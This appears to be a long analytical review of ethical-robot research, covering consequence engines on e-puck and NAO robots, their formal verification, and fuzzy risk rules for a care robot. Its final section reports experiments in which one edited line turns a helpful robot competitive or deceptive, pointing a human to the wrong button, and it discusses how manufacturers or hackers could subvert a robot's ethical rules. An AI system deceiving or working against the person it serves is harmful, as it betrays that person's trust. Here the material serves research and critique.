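| Intercept human 1 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 4 |
| Drive to the goal | 10 + 10 = 20 | 0 |
| Drive at human 2, through the hole | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 |
| Stand still | 10 + 10 = 20 | 0 |

The filter for humans keeps only the first action, so the robot intercepts human 1 and the filter for robots has nothing left to remove.

An earlier version of the program scored each action by its worst human outcome instead of the sum. All four actions would then score 10 for humans, so the robot would choose based on its own safety and abandon a human it could have saved. Verifiable Autonomy's *Developing an Ethical Consequence Engine* (2014), the project's public lab notebook, records that Dennis corrected this on 1 October 2014. In the simulated dilemma described below, human 1 fell in 12.5% of runs before the correction and in none afterwards.

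Filtering for each actor in turn also fixes the flaw in the 2014 if-then rule, which could let the robot drive into the hole needlessly. The filter for robots removes that action from the ones that are safe for the human.

The robot would still drop into the hole to spare a human a light bump, as it would under the if-then rule. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language cannot express exceptions when a very bad outcome for the robot should outweigh a minor one for a human. Because the model adds up severities, three light collisions score 12 with the values above, which is worse than one fatal fall at 10. This makes no difference with two humans, but a designer who wanted a fall always to count as worse would need to space the values further apart as more people were involved.

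### The dilemma on a 5 by 5 grid

To test the engine, Dennis and colleagues built a simplified version of the dilemma with two proxy humans. The world is a 5 by 5 grid with the hole in the central square. The robot and both humans start in a column along one side, and the robot's goal is on the other side of the hole.

In each time step, the robot can move in a straight line to any square. Each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole, unless the robot collides with that human. The program works out which squares the robot would cross and predicts a fall if they include the hole, or a collision if they include a human. It also predicts that any human standing next to the hole will fall in. The prototype took less than a week to produce.

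AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fall, because they sometimes do. The robot cannot drive straight through the hole, so it first moves to a far corner, the closest square to the goal that it can safely reach. If human 2 has meanwhile stepped next to the hole, the hole lies directly between the robot and the human, and the robot would fall in before reaching the human.

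The researchers then added two markers to the simulation, one for "this human is in danger" and one for "there is a safe path to this human". The markers did not affect the robot's behaviour, but AJPF could refer to them. Dennis and colleagues used the markers to prove that if a human is in danger and the robot can safely reach them, the human never falls. In the slides *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, Dennis (2023) states the condition slightly differently: the robot must always be able to find a safe path to the human when it believes the human is in danger.

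The proof works for both humans because, in this grid, the robot never has to choose between them, even when they step forward together. Whenever both are in danger, the robot is already in its corner and the hole blocks its way to human 2. Two far corners are equally close to the goal, and the program always picks the same one. Dennis and colleagues note that the outcome would have been different if the robot had picked at random. By symmetry, each human would then have faced half of the risk that fell entirely on human 2.

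In a more general test, the researchers removed the grid and checked the engine on its own. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: a human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, a human is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. That makes 16 combinations per action and 65,536 in all. AJPF proved that the engine selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if every alternative is predicted to do the same. It also proved that the engine selects an action in which the robot falls only if, in every alternative, a human or the robot falls or a human is in a collision. According to the notebook, one of the proofs took almost two hours.

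These results hold for any layout, which makes them more useful than the proofs about the grid. But each outcome could occur only once per action, so the check did not cover cases like the one where three collisions outweigh a death.

### The probabilities, and a figure that seems to be reversed

A proof of this kind gives only a yes-or-no result, so to find out how often a human falls, the researchers exported AJPF's map of the program's possible states to PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities. The final map had just 58 states. PRISM calculates the probability of an event from the whole map, so the result has no sampling error, unlike an estimate from a series of trials.

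Dennis and colleagues report that human 1 never falls and that human 2 falls with a probability of 0.71875. The second figure appears to be the probability that human 2 never falls. In the notebook's raw PRISM output, 0.71875 is the result of a query that begins with the operator G, followed by "not human 2 in hole", and PRISM's *Property Specification* defines G as "always". The probability of a fall would then be 0.28125, or 9/32.

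The same answer follows from the rules of the grid. Human 2 has a 1/2 chance of stepping next to the hole during the robot's first move, then a 1/2 chance of falling in during the second, before the robot can get round the hole. This happens in 1/4 of runs. In another 1/32, the robot rescues human 1 first, and human 2 steps up to the edge and falls while the robot is on its way back to the goal, with the hole again between them. The total is 9/32. A probability of 72% would also be hard to explain, because human 2 needs two steps to fall. Even with no rescuer, the chance of a fall would take five time steps to exceed 70%, and the robot often reaches its goal in two.

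On the corrected reading, both humans survive in about 72% of runs, one falls in 28%, and the robot never loses both. The physical robot did much worse, losing both proxy humans in 14 of its 33 runs. Part of the gap arises because in a quarter of the grid runs, neither human moves in the first step and the robot reaches its goal before anyone needs rescuing, whereas in the physical runs both proxy humans always headed for the hole.

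Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their cruder environment, in which the robot can reach any square in one time step. The humans in their model also move at random, while the e-pucks moved steadily.

The robot's unlimited speed matters most, because it rules out the dithering that Winfield and colleagues observed. A rescue in the grid takes a single step, so the robot cannot change its decision partway through. The checker therefore could not find dithering, even though it searched every possible run of the model. A finer grid, with rescues that took several steps, would probably have exposed the problem, but it would also have created many more states to check.

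### From the model to the robot

Dennis's slides show where such a proof applies. Sensors produce data, software turns the data into beliefs, the decision-maker picks an action, and the control system carries it out, with some effect in the real world. Verification covers the decision-maker for every combination of beliefs it might receive, but it doesn't establish whether those beliefs are true.

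Testing and proof therefore have different gaps. The 2014 trials included real motors, delays and noise but only a few dozen runs, while the 2015 proofs cover all runs of a modelled world that omits these. The group combined the two only in 2019, when it connected a verified decision-maker with ranked rules to a physical robot. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a more recent way to narrow the gap in sensing, which is to account for the uncertainty of deep-learning-based perception during verification. Researchers have applied this to controllers for mobile robots.

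Dennis and colleagues conclude that the engine selects actions that keep humans out of harm's way "if it can do so". Even within the model, the proofs show this only for one move at a time. The engine simulates a single action and cannot detect when that action will leave the robot with only bad options afterwards, a limit the researchers acknowledge. For example, it allows the move to the far corner because that move harms nobody, but a robot that simulated two moves ahead might have waited on the near side, where it could still reach either human.

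The engine also rates an outcome as equally bad in every context. *Formal Raising* (2026), a paper on building verified ethical properties into AI, cites later work in which Ghosh and Smith include changes of context when model checking a drone's ethical behaviour.

A proof also cannot show that the severity numbers are right. Dennis suggests that the people affected could approve a system's rules or values, and that engineers could then prove that the system always takes the least bad option by those standards. But people can approve rules without foreseeing their consequences. In one of her examples, a smart home would not evacuate its residents in a fire. It assigns −1 to people leaving the house and +10 to people being safe, which looks reasonable. But its ethical principle also forbids it to intend any negative consequence, and it would have to intend that people leave the house as the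 means to their safety. A proof that the home follows its principle would therefore not show that it keeps residents safe. Dennis recommends also checking basic safety requirements and specific scenarios where people know what the right choice is.

The Verifiable Autonomy project called the work "only preliminary" and the scenario used to prove correct selection "very abstract" in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2014), a blog post announcing the paper.

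### Checking fuzzy rules against experts

In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) present another way to build an ethical decision model that engineers can check. They cite the 2015 reconstruction as one of the few earlier projects with a formal evaluation. Their model uses rules written by experts to estimate the risk of harm and picks an action to match that risk, without simulating outcomes.

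The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A patient's illness might be "severe" to degree 0.9, for instance, instead of simply severe or not. In Dyoub and Lisi's example, a care robot brings medicine to a competent adult who refuses it. The robot rates the severity of her illness and her mental condition from 0 to 10, converts each rating into degrees of truth, and applies nine combinations to find the risk of physical harm:

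| Severity of illness | Good mental condition | Average | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |
| Medium | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| High | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |

The robot accepts her refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again at once if it is high.

To verify these rules, Dyoub and Lisi turn them into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from conditions to conclusions whenever a rule applies. They then trace the states that the tokens can reach, much as in model checking, to find structural errors such as rules that contradict or duplicate one another, form loops or lead nowhere. They report no missing links, loops or duplicates in the example.

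A second stage, validation, compares the model with a reference model drawn up with medical experts. This addresses whether the rules are any good, which the 2015 proofs left open. The comparison showed that the robot's rules ignored the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, so Dyoub and Lisi added those consequences.

They then tested two cases with numbers. Each rule has a certainty factor, and the truth of its conclusion is the lowest truth among its conditions multiplied by that factor. For a patient whose illness is severe to degree 0.9 and whose mental condition is bad to degree 0.8, the truth of "high risk" is

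$$\min(0.9,\,0.8)\times 0.9=0.72,$$

which passes the experts' threshold of 0.7. In the second case, the experts expected the robot to try again later, also with a truth above 0.7, but the model reached only 0.64 and failed.

Dyoub and Lisi conclude that the model still contains errors, but the problem may lie in the arithmetic of their method. The second case needs two rules in a row, each with a certainty of 0.8, and their calculation applies only the first. Applying both rules with their formula gives 0.51. Even with completely true inputs, two such rules could give at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so no patient could meet the experts' threshold.

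So far, Dyoub and Lisi have programmed only the part that estimates risk, and they are still working on the rest of the decision model.

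## 2016–2017: The model moved to humanoid robots

While Dennis and colleagues were verifying the consequence engine, the Bristol group was rebuilding it for the NAO, a humanoid robot about 60 cm tall that can walk, talk and turn its head. The Andersons had used the same robot. Winfield (2015), in *Towards ethical robots*, explains that because NAOs are humanoid, they suit research on how robots interact with people better than e-pucks do. The two robots have "almost nothing in common", so Dieter Vanderelst, the project's postdoctoral researcher, had to rebuild the engine from scratch, along with the tools for running experiments.

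Vanderelst and Winfield described the new version in a 2016 preprint, *An architecture for ethical robots*, and in a journal article published online in May 2017, in a volume dated 2018. Both cover the same four experiments, but they give different formulas for scoring the robot's options, and the earlier formula protects people better. In both, the engine has become the "ethical layer" and covers all three of Asimov's laws. An e-puck could not take orders, but a NAO recognises speech, so the researchers could now test the Second Law too.

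### Simulation instead of logic

In the journal article, Vanderelst and Winfield also give a new reason for using simulation. Most earlier software for ethical robots, like Arkin's governor, relied on symbolic logic. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that people do not seem to think by manipulating abstract symbols, and they prefer the simulation theory of cognition, which treats thinking as covert action. When a person thinks about opening a door, for example, associations from past experience supply what she would see and feel, and these imagined sensations prompt the next imagined movement.

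Vanderelst and Winfield add that mental simulation may also underlie empathy. They suggest that a robot could judge an action by predicting how the people affected would feel, at least when it has little time.

The software Vanderelst and Winfield built is much simpler than this. It predicts no sensations or emotions, and represents the robot and the human as two points moving in straight lines. They acknowledge that cognitive scientists have not worked out the computations behind mental simulation, so they designed their own based on what the robot needed. They call the result a minimal form of functional imagination. The theory therefore explains why they chose simulation, but the robot's success is not evidence for the theory. The robot's last step is still an if-then rule, applied to the predicted outcomes, and they offer their method as an addition to logical frameworks.

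*An architecture for ethical robots* gives a more practical argument for simulation. A simulation can correctly predict outcomes in a situation the robot has never met, so the designers don't have to analyse every hazard in advance. They still have to tell the robot which objects are dangerous. The alternative, storing links between actions and outcomes, would probably take less computing.

### From thirty candidate actions to five

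The NAO experiments took place in an arena of 3 by 2.5 m. Two small tables marked the possible destinations, A and B, and the researchers designated one of them as dangerous. A blue NAO carried the ethical layer and a red one was the proxy human. The ethical layer ran about once a second, and each cycle went as follows:

1. The software infers where the proxy human is going. It compares the direction of the proxy human's gaze with the direction of each table, and picks the table with the smaller angle.
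2. It draws a straight line from the proxy human to that table as the predicted path.
3. It lists up to five candidate actions for the ethical robot: walk to A, walk to B, or walk to one of three evenly spaced points on the predicted path. It drops any that the robot could not reach before the proxy human.
4. For each remaining action, it extends both robots' movements at their estimated speeds. If they would come within 0.5 m of each other, it assumes that both stop there, because their collision avoidance works at that distance. Otherwise, it assumes that both reach their destinations.
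5. It scores the final positions, and can replace the robot's current destination with a better one.

If the proxy human is moving at less than 0.005 m/s, the software treats it as standing still and considers only the two tables.

The e-pucks' engine had tested 30 grid points. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues explained in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019) that a grid was feasible only because the e-puck experiment was so constrained, and that most settings would have too many possible actions to evaluate. Vanderelst and Winfield wanted a short list of actions to keep the robot responsive.

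However, the short list reflects the designers' decision about what a rescue would look like. Three of the five candidates would put the robot in the human's way, so the layer only had to determine whether a rescue was needed and where. Dennis and Fisher make a similar point about the software that proposes the options, which they say was clearly using ethical considerations implicitly. This weakens the case for an ethical layer that engineers can add to any controller, because a controller designed only to deliver packages would never propose stepping in front of somebody.

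In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield partly addressed this problem by giving the ethical layer its own module for generating actions. They also proposed a feedback loop but did not build it for these trials. With this loop, for example, if the robot predicted that opening a door would hit someone, the evaluation could prompt it to consider warning them first.

The software also simplifies by scoring only final positions, so a person who walked through a danger on the way to a safe destination would count as safe. This could not happen in the arena, where the only danger was at one of the two destinations, but it would have been a serious flaw in the e-puck experiments, where the danger was a hole.

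### Scoring safety and obedience

The layer measures safety by distance. If a robot or a proxy human ends up $d$ metres from the dangerous table, its safety is

$$I(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d-0.25)}}.$$

This function is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1. The 10 sets how steep the curve is, and the 0.25 puts its midpoint at 25 cm.

| Final distance from the danger | Safety |
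|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.08 |
| 0.25 m | 0.50 |
| 0.36 m | 0.75 |
| 0.5 m | 0.92 |
| 1 m | 1.00 |

Let $I_h$ be the proxy human's safety and $I_e$ the ethical robot's. Let $O$ be 1 if an action carries out an order, −1 if it disregards one, and 0 if there is no order. In the journal article, the desirability score of an action is then

$$D=\begin{cases}I_e+0.75\,O & \text{if } I_h>0.75,\\ I_h & \text{if } I_h\le 0.75.\end{cases}$$

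The upper line applies when the human would end up more than 36 cm from the danger, a distance that counts as safe. The score then depends on the robot's own safety and on obedience. If the human would end up closer, the score depends only on the human's safety.

The 0.75 in the upper line has to multiply the obedience term for the formula to match the reported results. If it were subtracted instead, a rescue against orders could never score above −0.75, and the robot would have obeyed in the fourth experiment. Multiplying makes obeying worth 1.5 points more than disobeying. The robot's own safety can vary by only 0.92, so an order always outweighs self-preservation when the human is safe either way.

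The layer overrides the robot's current destination only if the best action scores at least 0.2 more than the next best. Vanderelst and Winfield call this margin hysteresis and introduced it to prevent noise in the scores from causing needless switching.

Dennis and Fisher describe both the e-puck and NAO versions as using a weighted sum that includes the robot's distance from its goal, but the NAO formula has no such term. The NAO robot pursues its own goal only when the layer does not override the controller or when the goal is the best-scoring place. The formula contains all of the robot's values, and *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) shows that changing the score is enough to make the same robot act against the person it was helping.

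### The four experiments

The experiments tested whether the robot protects itself and whether it ranks the laws correctly when they conflict. Vanderelst and Winfield plotted five trials of each experiment. They used the same code throughout and changed only the robots' starting goals, the location of the danger and the order given.

| Experiment | Danger | Proxy human | Ethical robot's instructions | Result |
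|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | B | Stands still | Default goal B | Goes to A instead |
| 2. Obedience | B | Stands still | Ordered to B | Goes to B |
| 3. Human safety | A | Walks to A | Default goal B | Stops the human, then goes to B |
| 4. Safety against an order | A | Walks to A | Ordered to B | Stops the human, then goes to B |

The proxy human gave orders by saying "Go to location A" or "Go to location B", and the ethical robot used speech recognition to detect them. Vanderelst and Winfield mistakenly call B the safe position at one point in their account of experiment 1, but B was the dangerous table and the robot went to A.

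Experiments 1 and 2 differed only in whether the robot received a spoken order, and the order reversed its behaviour. Without the order, the formula gives walking to the dangerous table a score of 0.08 and walking to the safe table a score of 1.00. With the order, the scores are 0.83 for the dangerous table and 0.25 for the safe one.

Experiment 4 is less informative because the robot was already heading for B in experiment 3, so the order to go there did not change its behavior. The order did not prevent a rescue, however. *An architecture for ethical robots* also reports a variant in which the researchers moved the danger from A to B. The human's destination was then safe, and the robot ignored the human and walked to the dangerous table as ordered. So the robot did not simply intercept anyone who moved.

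Vanderelst and Winfield emphasise that in experiment 3 the robot came closer to the danger than the human did, which put it at some risk. The NAO's score includes a penalty for such risk, unlike the score used in the e-puck trials. But the penalty was probably small, because a robot loses less than a thousandth of a point at 1 m from the danger and 0.08 points at 0.5 m.

### Does the score always put people first?

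This example applies the formula to experiments 3 and 4, using illustrative distances. Suppose the robot can block the human's path either 1 m or 0.5 m from the dangerous table, and the human stops 0.5 m short of the robot.

| Robot's action | Human's final distance from danger | Robot's final distance from danger | Score in experiment 3 | Score in experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to B | 0 m | Far away | 0.08 | 0.08 |
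| Block the path early | 1.5 m | 1 m | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Block the path late | 1 m | 0.5 m | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Walk to A | 0.5 m | 0 m | 0.08 | −0.67 |

Blocking the path early ranks first in both columns, which matches what the robot did, but the 0.2 margin is inconsistent with the robot's behavior. In experiment 3, the scores for the two ways of blocking the path differ by only 0.08. In experiment 4, disobeying scores at most 0.25, so a rescue can outscore "walk to B" by at most 0.17, wherever the robots are standing. If the layer had applied the margin as the journal article describes it, the robot would have let the human reach the danger.

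The robots probably used the margin defined in the preprint, which is the difference between the best action and the worst. That difference is 0.92 in both columns, so the layer would intervene. Vanderelst and Winfield published their code and data, so it should be possible to check which margin the robots used.

The formula ensures that the robot follows the First Law only at some distances, and a different margin would not fix this. Suppose obeying an order would leave the human 30 cm from the danger. The human would be in danger by the formula's own threshold, but obeying scores 0.62 and the best possible rescue scores 0.25, so the robot would obey. The same happens whenever, without a rescue, the human would end up between about 14 and 36 cm away.

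The model has a similar gap when nobody has given an order. It scores a rescue by the robot's safety and doing nothing by the human's, using the same curve for both. The robot therefore prefers a rescue only if it would end up farther from the danger than the human otherwise would. This makes no difference when the human is walking right up to the dangerous table, as in the trials. But if the robot had to stand 20 cm from the danger to save someone who would otherwise stop 30 cm from it, it would not attempt the rescue, even though the First Law outranks the Third.

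The scoring rule in *An architecture for ethical robots* doesn't have this problem. If nobody has given an order and the human is safe, it adds the human's and the robot's safety values. In all other cases it uses the human's value alone. Without an order, any action that leaves the human safe scores above 0.82, and any other action scores 0.75 or less. When there is an order, the score always rises with the human's safety.

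That rule has no term for obedience. In experiment 2, both tables scored the same because the human was equally safe either way, so the layer left the controller to carry out the order. The later formula rewards obedience directly, which is an improvement if the layer is supposed to enforce orders, but it no longer provides the guarantee. Adding 1.5 to its upper line would restore the guarantee, because every action that kept the human safe would then score at least 0.82.

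Vanderelst and Winfield say they chose the sigmoid's two parameters arbitrarily and that other values give qualitatively similar results. The second claim seems right for the preprint's rule but not for the later one. With a slope of 4 instead of 10, a human who reached the danger would score 0.27, which is more than any rescue against orders could score, so the robot in experiment 4 would have let the human reach the danger.

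### Two proxy humans again

Vanderelst and Winfield also tested the NAO with two proxy humans, a test they report in the preprint but not in the journal article. Both tables were dangerous, and each human headed for a different one. One human walked as fast as the ethical robot, and the other walked more slowly. The robot went to save the slower human, whichever side that human was on.

They had not foreseen this, and say it could be seen as unethical, since a reasonable rescuer would first help the person closest to danger and then try to reach the other. The robot does the opposite because it evaluates one action at a time. The layer adds up the two humans' safety values, and a human stopped 1 m from the danger adds slightly more to the total than one stopped at 0.5 m. The calculation does not account for the slow human being able to wait.

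The robot might have saved both humans by stopping the fast one first. If each human had 2 m to walk, the fast one would arrive in about 25 s and the slow one in 67 s. After stopping the fast one, the robot would still have had more than 40 s to reach the other, enough time to walk over 3 m. Simulating two actions in a row would have revealed this option, but the model, like the 2015 one, did not look that far ahead.

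In ten further trials, both humans had the same nominal speed, and random variation determined which one the robot tried to save. Winfield shows five trials of the balanced dilemma in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*. In three of them, the robot started towards one human and then switched to the other, as the e-puck had.

The 0.2 margin does not prevent this dithering, because it compares the best action with the worst and so tests only whether the choice matters at all. Two nearly equal rescues can still swap rank every second, even after the robot has begun one of them. Hysteresis would instead compare each new option with the robot's current one.

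Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineers should use formal verification to detect this kind of unwanted behaviour. This would help only if somebody thought to model humans with different speeds and to specify who should come first. The designers had not thought to look for this problem, which appeared when the robot was run.

### What the trials leave open

Winfield writes that the humanoid robot "reliably" intervenes, and the published trials show no failures. However, five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 48%, at the 95% confidence level. More trials of the same layout would narrow that range but would not show how the robot copes with a different layout. Nallur comments that checking whether this robot's ethical sense is correct requires expensive and careful experiments. The four main experiments were relatively easy to judge because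 Asimov's laws determined the right answer to each in advance.

The proxy human was also unusually easy to predict. It had only two possible destinations, and its software turned its head towards the one it was walking to, so its gaze was a dependable clue. A person might look at her phone or at somebody across the room. The proxy human walked in a straight line at no more than 0.03 m/s, taking more than a minute to cover 2 m. The ethical robot could walk at 0.08 m/s, about 2.7 times as fast, whereas the e-puck rescuer had been only about 1.4 times as fast as its proxy human. People usually walk at well over 1 m/s, so a NAO could rarely catch one.

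The proxy human seems to have stayed where it stopped while the ethical robot left for B. A person would be more likely to wait for the robot to move and then carry on. The ethical layer doesn't handle this, because it predicts no path for anyone standing still. The robot would have to detect the person setting off again and come back, perhaps repeatedly.

The proxy human also could never get within the range that counts as dangerous. The collision avoidance stopped both robots half a metre from each other and from their goal, and the formula gives a safety of 0.92 at half a metre from the goal. The simulation left out the stop before the goal, so the simulated human walked right up to the table. If the simulation had included that stop, the layer would have predicted no danger and made no rescue.

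The robot needed to perceive little for itself. Four overhead cameras tracked reflective beads on the robots' helmets and on the tables 30 times a second, and a desktop computer used this data to control the robots over WiFi. The researchers told the software which table was dangerous. Winfield told the electronics magazine Elektor that accurate sensing was among the hard problems still to solve, and that a practical ethical robot was "still a long way ahead".

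Walking robots are also more likely to fall than wheeled ones, and Bremner and colleagues point out that a NAO's risk of falling grows with the distance it walks. The 2017 score ignores this risk, so it could favour a long walk over a shorter one that was more likely to succeed. They also criticise the use of a single number because it makes the robot's decisions hard to understand and verify. The gaps in the formula support this criticism, since they become apparent only when one works out the scores for particular distances.

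The NAO's ability to speak allowed one improvement. In experiments Winfield describes, the ethical robot calls out "danger!" to the proxy human. If the human answers "ok, understood", the robot changes its model of her from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and does not intervene. This partly answers Moor's worry about robots that interfere with risky human plans. But this approach assumes that anyone who says she has understood really has, which may be wrong for a small child or a confused patient.

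In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield suggest starting practical use with narrow tasks, such as reminding a patient to take her medicine. The robot would keep reminding her as long as the predicted benefit of taking the medicine, or the predicted harm of missing it, was above a threshold. A health worker or a database would supply those predictions. The robot would still choose actions by their consequences, but it would not use the simulation of movement, which is the most developed part of the NAO's ethical layer. Dennis and Fisher argue that simulation can predict risks to safety but not other risks, such as those to a person's autonomy, so a robot with broader responsibilities would need other ways to identify them.

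### What survived the change of robot

Vanderelst and Winfield kept the overall method that Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used on e-puck robots, along with most of the perception support provided by the laboratory. They replaced nearly all the details of how the robot predicts and scores outcomes.

| Part of the model | E-puck, 2014 | NAO, 2016–2017 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic method | Simulate each option, score it, then act | Same | Kept |
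| Place in the software | Separate from the ordinary controller | Same, now called the ethical layer | Kept |
| Tracking and computing | Overhead cameras, laptop over WiFi | Overhead cameras, desktop computer over WiFi | Kept |
| Knowledge of the danger | Programmed in advance | Programmed in advance | Kept |
| What stops the proxy human | Its own obstacle avoidance turns it away | Its own obstacle avoidance halts it | Kept in principle |
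| Memory of the last decision | None, so the robot dithers | None described, and the robot still dithers | Kept |
| Candidate actions | 30 grid points | Two tables and up to three points on the human's path | Rewritten |
| Where the human is going | Continues on its current heading | Walks to the table it is looking at | Rewritten |
| Prediction | Stage simulator, 10 s ahead | Straight lines to the final positions | Rewritten |
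| Scoring | Potential functions with penalties for danger | Sigmoid of distance, with a threshold for human safety | Rewritten |
| Time per cycle | 0.5 s | About 1 s | Changed |
| Orders | None | Spoken, and part of the 2017 score | New |

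## 2016–2018: The same robot made selfish or harmful

The desirability score alone determines which outcomes the NAO favors, so anyone who can edit the score can change whom the robot serves. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) demonstrated this with two NAOs. Changing one line of code turned a robot that helped the proxy human into one that competed with it, and then into one that steered it to the wrong choice.

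### A shell game with two buttons

In a shell game, a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and takes money from players who pick the wrong one. Vanderelst and Winfield imagine a player whose robot assistant, Walter, has X-ray vision and can point out the right cup.

In the laboratory version, two marked positions on the floor served as buttons, and a robot pressed one by walking onto it. The ethical robot knew from the start of each trial which button was correct, but the proxy human did not and set off towards a button the researchers had selected. Reaching the correct button counted as a reward for either robot, and reaching the wrong one as a penalty.

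About once a second, the ethical layer evaluated five candidate actions: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. It inferred the proxy human's destination from its direction of movement, rather than from its gaze as in the earlier trials, and then, as before, predicted where both robots would end up.

For pointing, the layer also had to assume that the proxy human would believe the hint, abandon its current goal and walk to the indicated button. This assumption was always correct because the researchers had programmed the proxy human to behave that way. The trials therefore show what a robot can do with a correct model of somebody's behaviour, but not how it would get that model.

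### One line decides whose outcome counts

The layer scored each robot's final position with the same sigmoid as before, but measured the distance from the wrong button instead of the dangerous table. If $I_h$ is the resulting value for the proxy human and $I_e$ the value for the ethical robot, the three versions differ only in the final score:

$$D=\begin{cases}I_h & \text{ethical},\\ I_e & \text{competitive},\\ -I_h & \text{aggressive}.\end{cases}$$

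The layer imposed the highest-scoring action if its score exceeded the lowest by more than 0.2. The preprint on the original ethical layer defines the margin the same way, which makes it more likely that the earlier rescues also used this definition.

Suppose the left button is correct and the proxy human is already walking towards it. For illustration, let the buttons be 1.5 m apart, with the ethical robot 1 m from each.

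| Robot's action | Where the human ends up | Ethical score | Competitive score | Aggressive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Correct button | 1.000 | 0.999 | −1.000 |
| Walk to the correct button | Blocked on the way there | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 |
| Walk to the wrong button | Correct button | 1.000 | 0.076 | −1.000 |
| Point to the correct button | Correct button | 1.000 | 0.999 | −1.000 |
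| Point to the wrong button | Wrong button | 0.076 | 0.999 | −0.076 |

The aggressive score favours only one action, pointing to the wrong button. The competitive score favours walking to the correct button. The ethical score rules out misleading the human but hardly separates the other four actions. Three of them leave the human in the same place, and they score the same even though in one the robot itself walks to the wrong button, because this version gives no weight to the robot's own outcome. In the trials the robot did nothing, but Vanderelst and Winfield don't explain how the software breaks ties.

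If the human is heading for the wrong button instead, the ethical version's best action is clearly to point to the correct one, and the aggressive version gains nothing by interfering.

The competitive score works less well than the trials suggest. It rewards distance from the wrong button and gives no credit for pressing the correct one. In the example, walking to the correct button scores only about 0.0005 higher than standing still. If the robot's starting point had been farther from the wrong button than the correct button was, the robot would have stayed there and collected no reward. Changing whom the robot benefits took one line, but making it reliably pursue its own reward would have required a better score.

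### What the robots did

Vanderelst and Winfield show three trials for each version and each initial choice by the proxy human, 18 in all.

| Version | Human starts towards the correct button | Human starts towards the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Robot does nothing, human reaches the correct button | Robot waves its arms to point to the correct button, human switches and reaches it |
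| Competitive | Robot walks to the correct button and blocks the human | Robot walks to the correct button, human reaches the wrong one |
| Aggressive | Robot points to the wrong button, human switches and reaches it | Robot does nothing, human reaches the wrong button |

A player who guesses between two buttons wins half the time. The proxy human always reached the correct button with the ethical version and never did with the other two. Three trials of each version are too few to estimate how reliable the robot is, but the argument depends only on the change of behaviour being possible. Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", since all three versions use the same predictions.

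A real player would be harder to deceive for long. The aggressive robot points only when she is heading for the correct button, and stays still when she is heading for the wrong one. Once she noticed this, she could win every round by ignoring its hints and changing direction whenever it stayed still. The robot would keep trying to mislead her, because its model is built on the assumption that she believes it. That assumption tends to stay true only if the robot's advice is good. Over repeated meetings, a robot that harms people by deceiving them would therefore need a better model of them than a helpful robot does. This protection doesn't extend to robots that can harm people physically, for example by running them over.

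### From predicting help to predicting harm

To help the player in the shell game, Walter must predict which cup she will choose and how she will react to a hint, and must represent her dislike of losing money. Vanderelst and Winfield point out that a robot built to make her lose would need exactly the same information. They expect future ethical robots to need some understanding of people's weaknesses, desires and emotions, and argue that better understanding gives unscrupulous people more scope for abuse. A robot with this understanding could also compete with its user for the benefit of whoever programmed it, as some software already does.

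Vanderelst and Winfield drew different conclusions from this in the two versions of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. In the 2016 preprint, they still advocated ethical robots. They argued that engineering could not prevent misuse, and that preventing it would require governance backed by legislation. By 2018 they thought that even strong governance might not be enough. They wrote that the risk of somebody compromising a robot's ethics was so great that it raised serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

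The 2018 paper considers three ways in which this could happen:

- A manufacturer could build in subtle unethical behaviour to exploit its customers. Vanderelst and Winfield compare this to Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions, which came to light in 2015. They see no technical remedy, though standards and the fear of a scandal would discourage it.
- A user or support engineer could choose harmful settings, by mistake or on purpose. The remedy is to have no adjustable ethics settings.
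- A hacker could change the rules, perhaps for a whole fleet of cars at once. Encryption would make this harder, as would requiring each robot to check its rules with a secure server, but a determined attacker might steal the keys.

The two versions also differ on what the robot should do if its check with the server fails. In the 2016 version it would shut down, which is reasonable for Walter but could be dangerous for a car on a motorway. In the 2018 version it would carry on without its ethical rules. An attacker who couldn't alter the rules could then still block the robot's connection and so stop it from rescuing anyone.

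### Is the risk peculiar to ethical robots?

Vanderelst and Winfield accept that hackers can attack any robot, but call explicitly ethical ones "uniquely vulnerable to cyber-attack" because a small number of rules governs their behaviour. In Poulsen and colleagues' reply to critics, Winfield is a little more cautious, calling such robots "unusually vulnerable". He describes the few lines of ethical code as a single point of vulnerability and says that compromising them would have especially dangerous consequences.

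The experiment doesn't test this comparison, because it has no robot without ethical rules. The corridor experiments with e-pucks provide a useful example of such a robot. It looked after only itself, and its engine subtracted a large penalty from the score of any action that would bring it too close to another robot. Changing the minus sign to a plus would make it steer towards the others. The same edit could make a delivery robot pursue people instead of avoiding them, if its planner used a similar penalty. The reversal is possible because the robot predicts where people will be and somebody can edit how it scores its actions, and neither requires the robot to have any ethics.

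This matters most for driverless cars, the example that most worries Vanderelst and Winfield. They argue that a car without explicit ethics is far harder to turn into a weapon. But a driverless car already has to detect pedestrians and predict their movements to avoid them, so most of the dangerous capability would be there without an ethical layer, though the layer might give an attacker a more convenient place to make the change.

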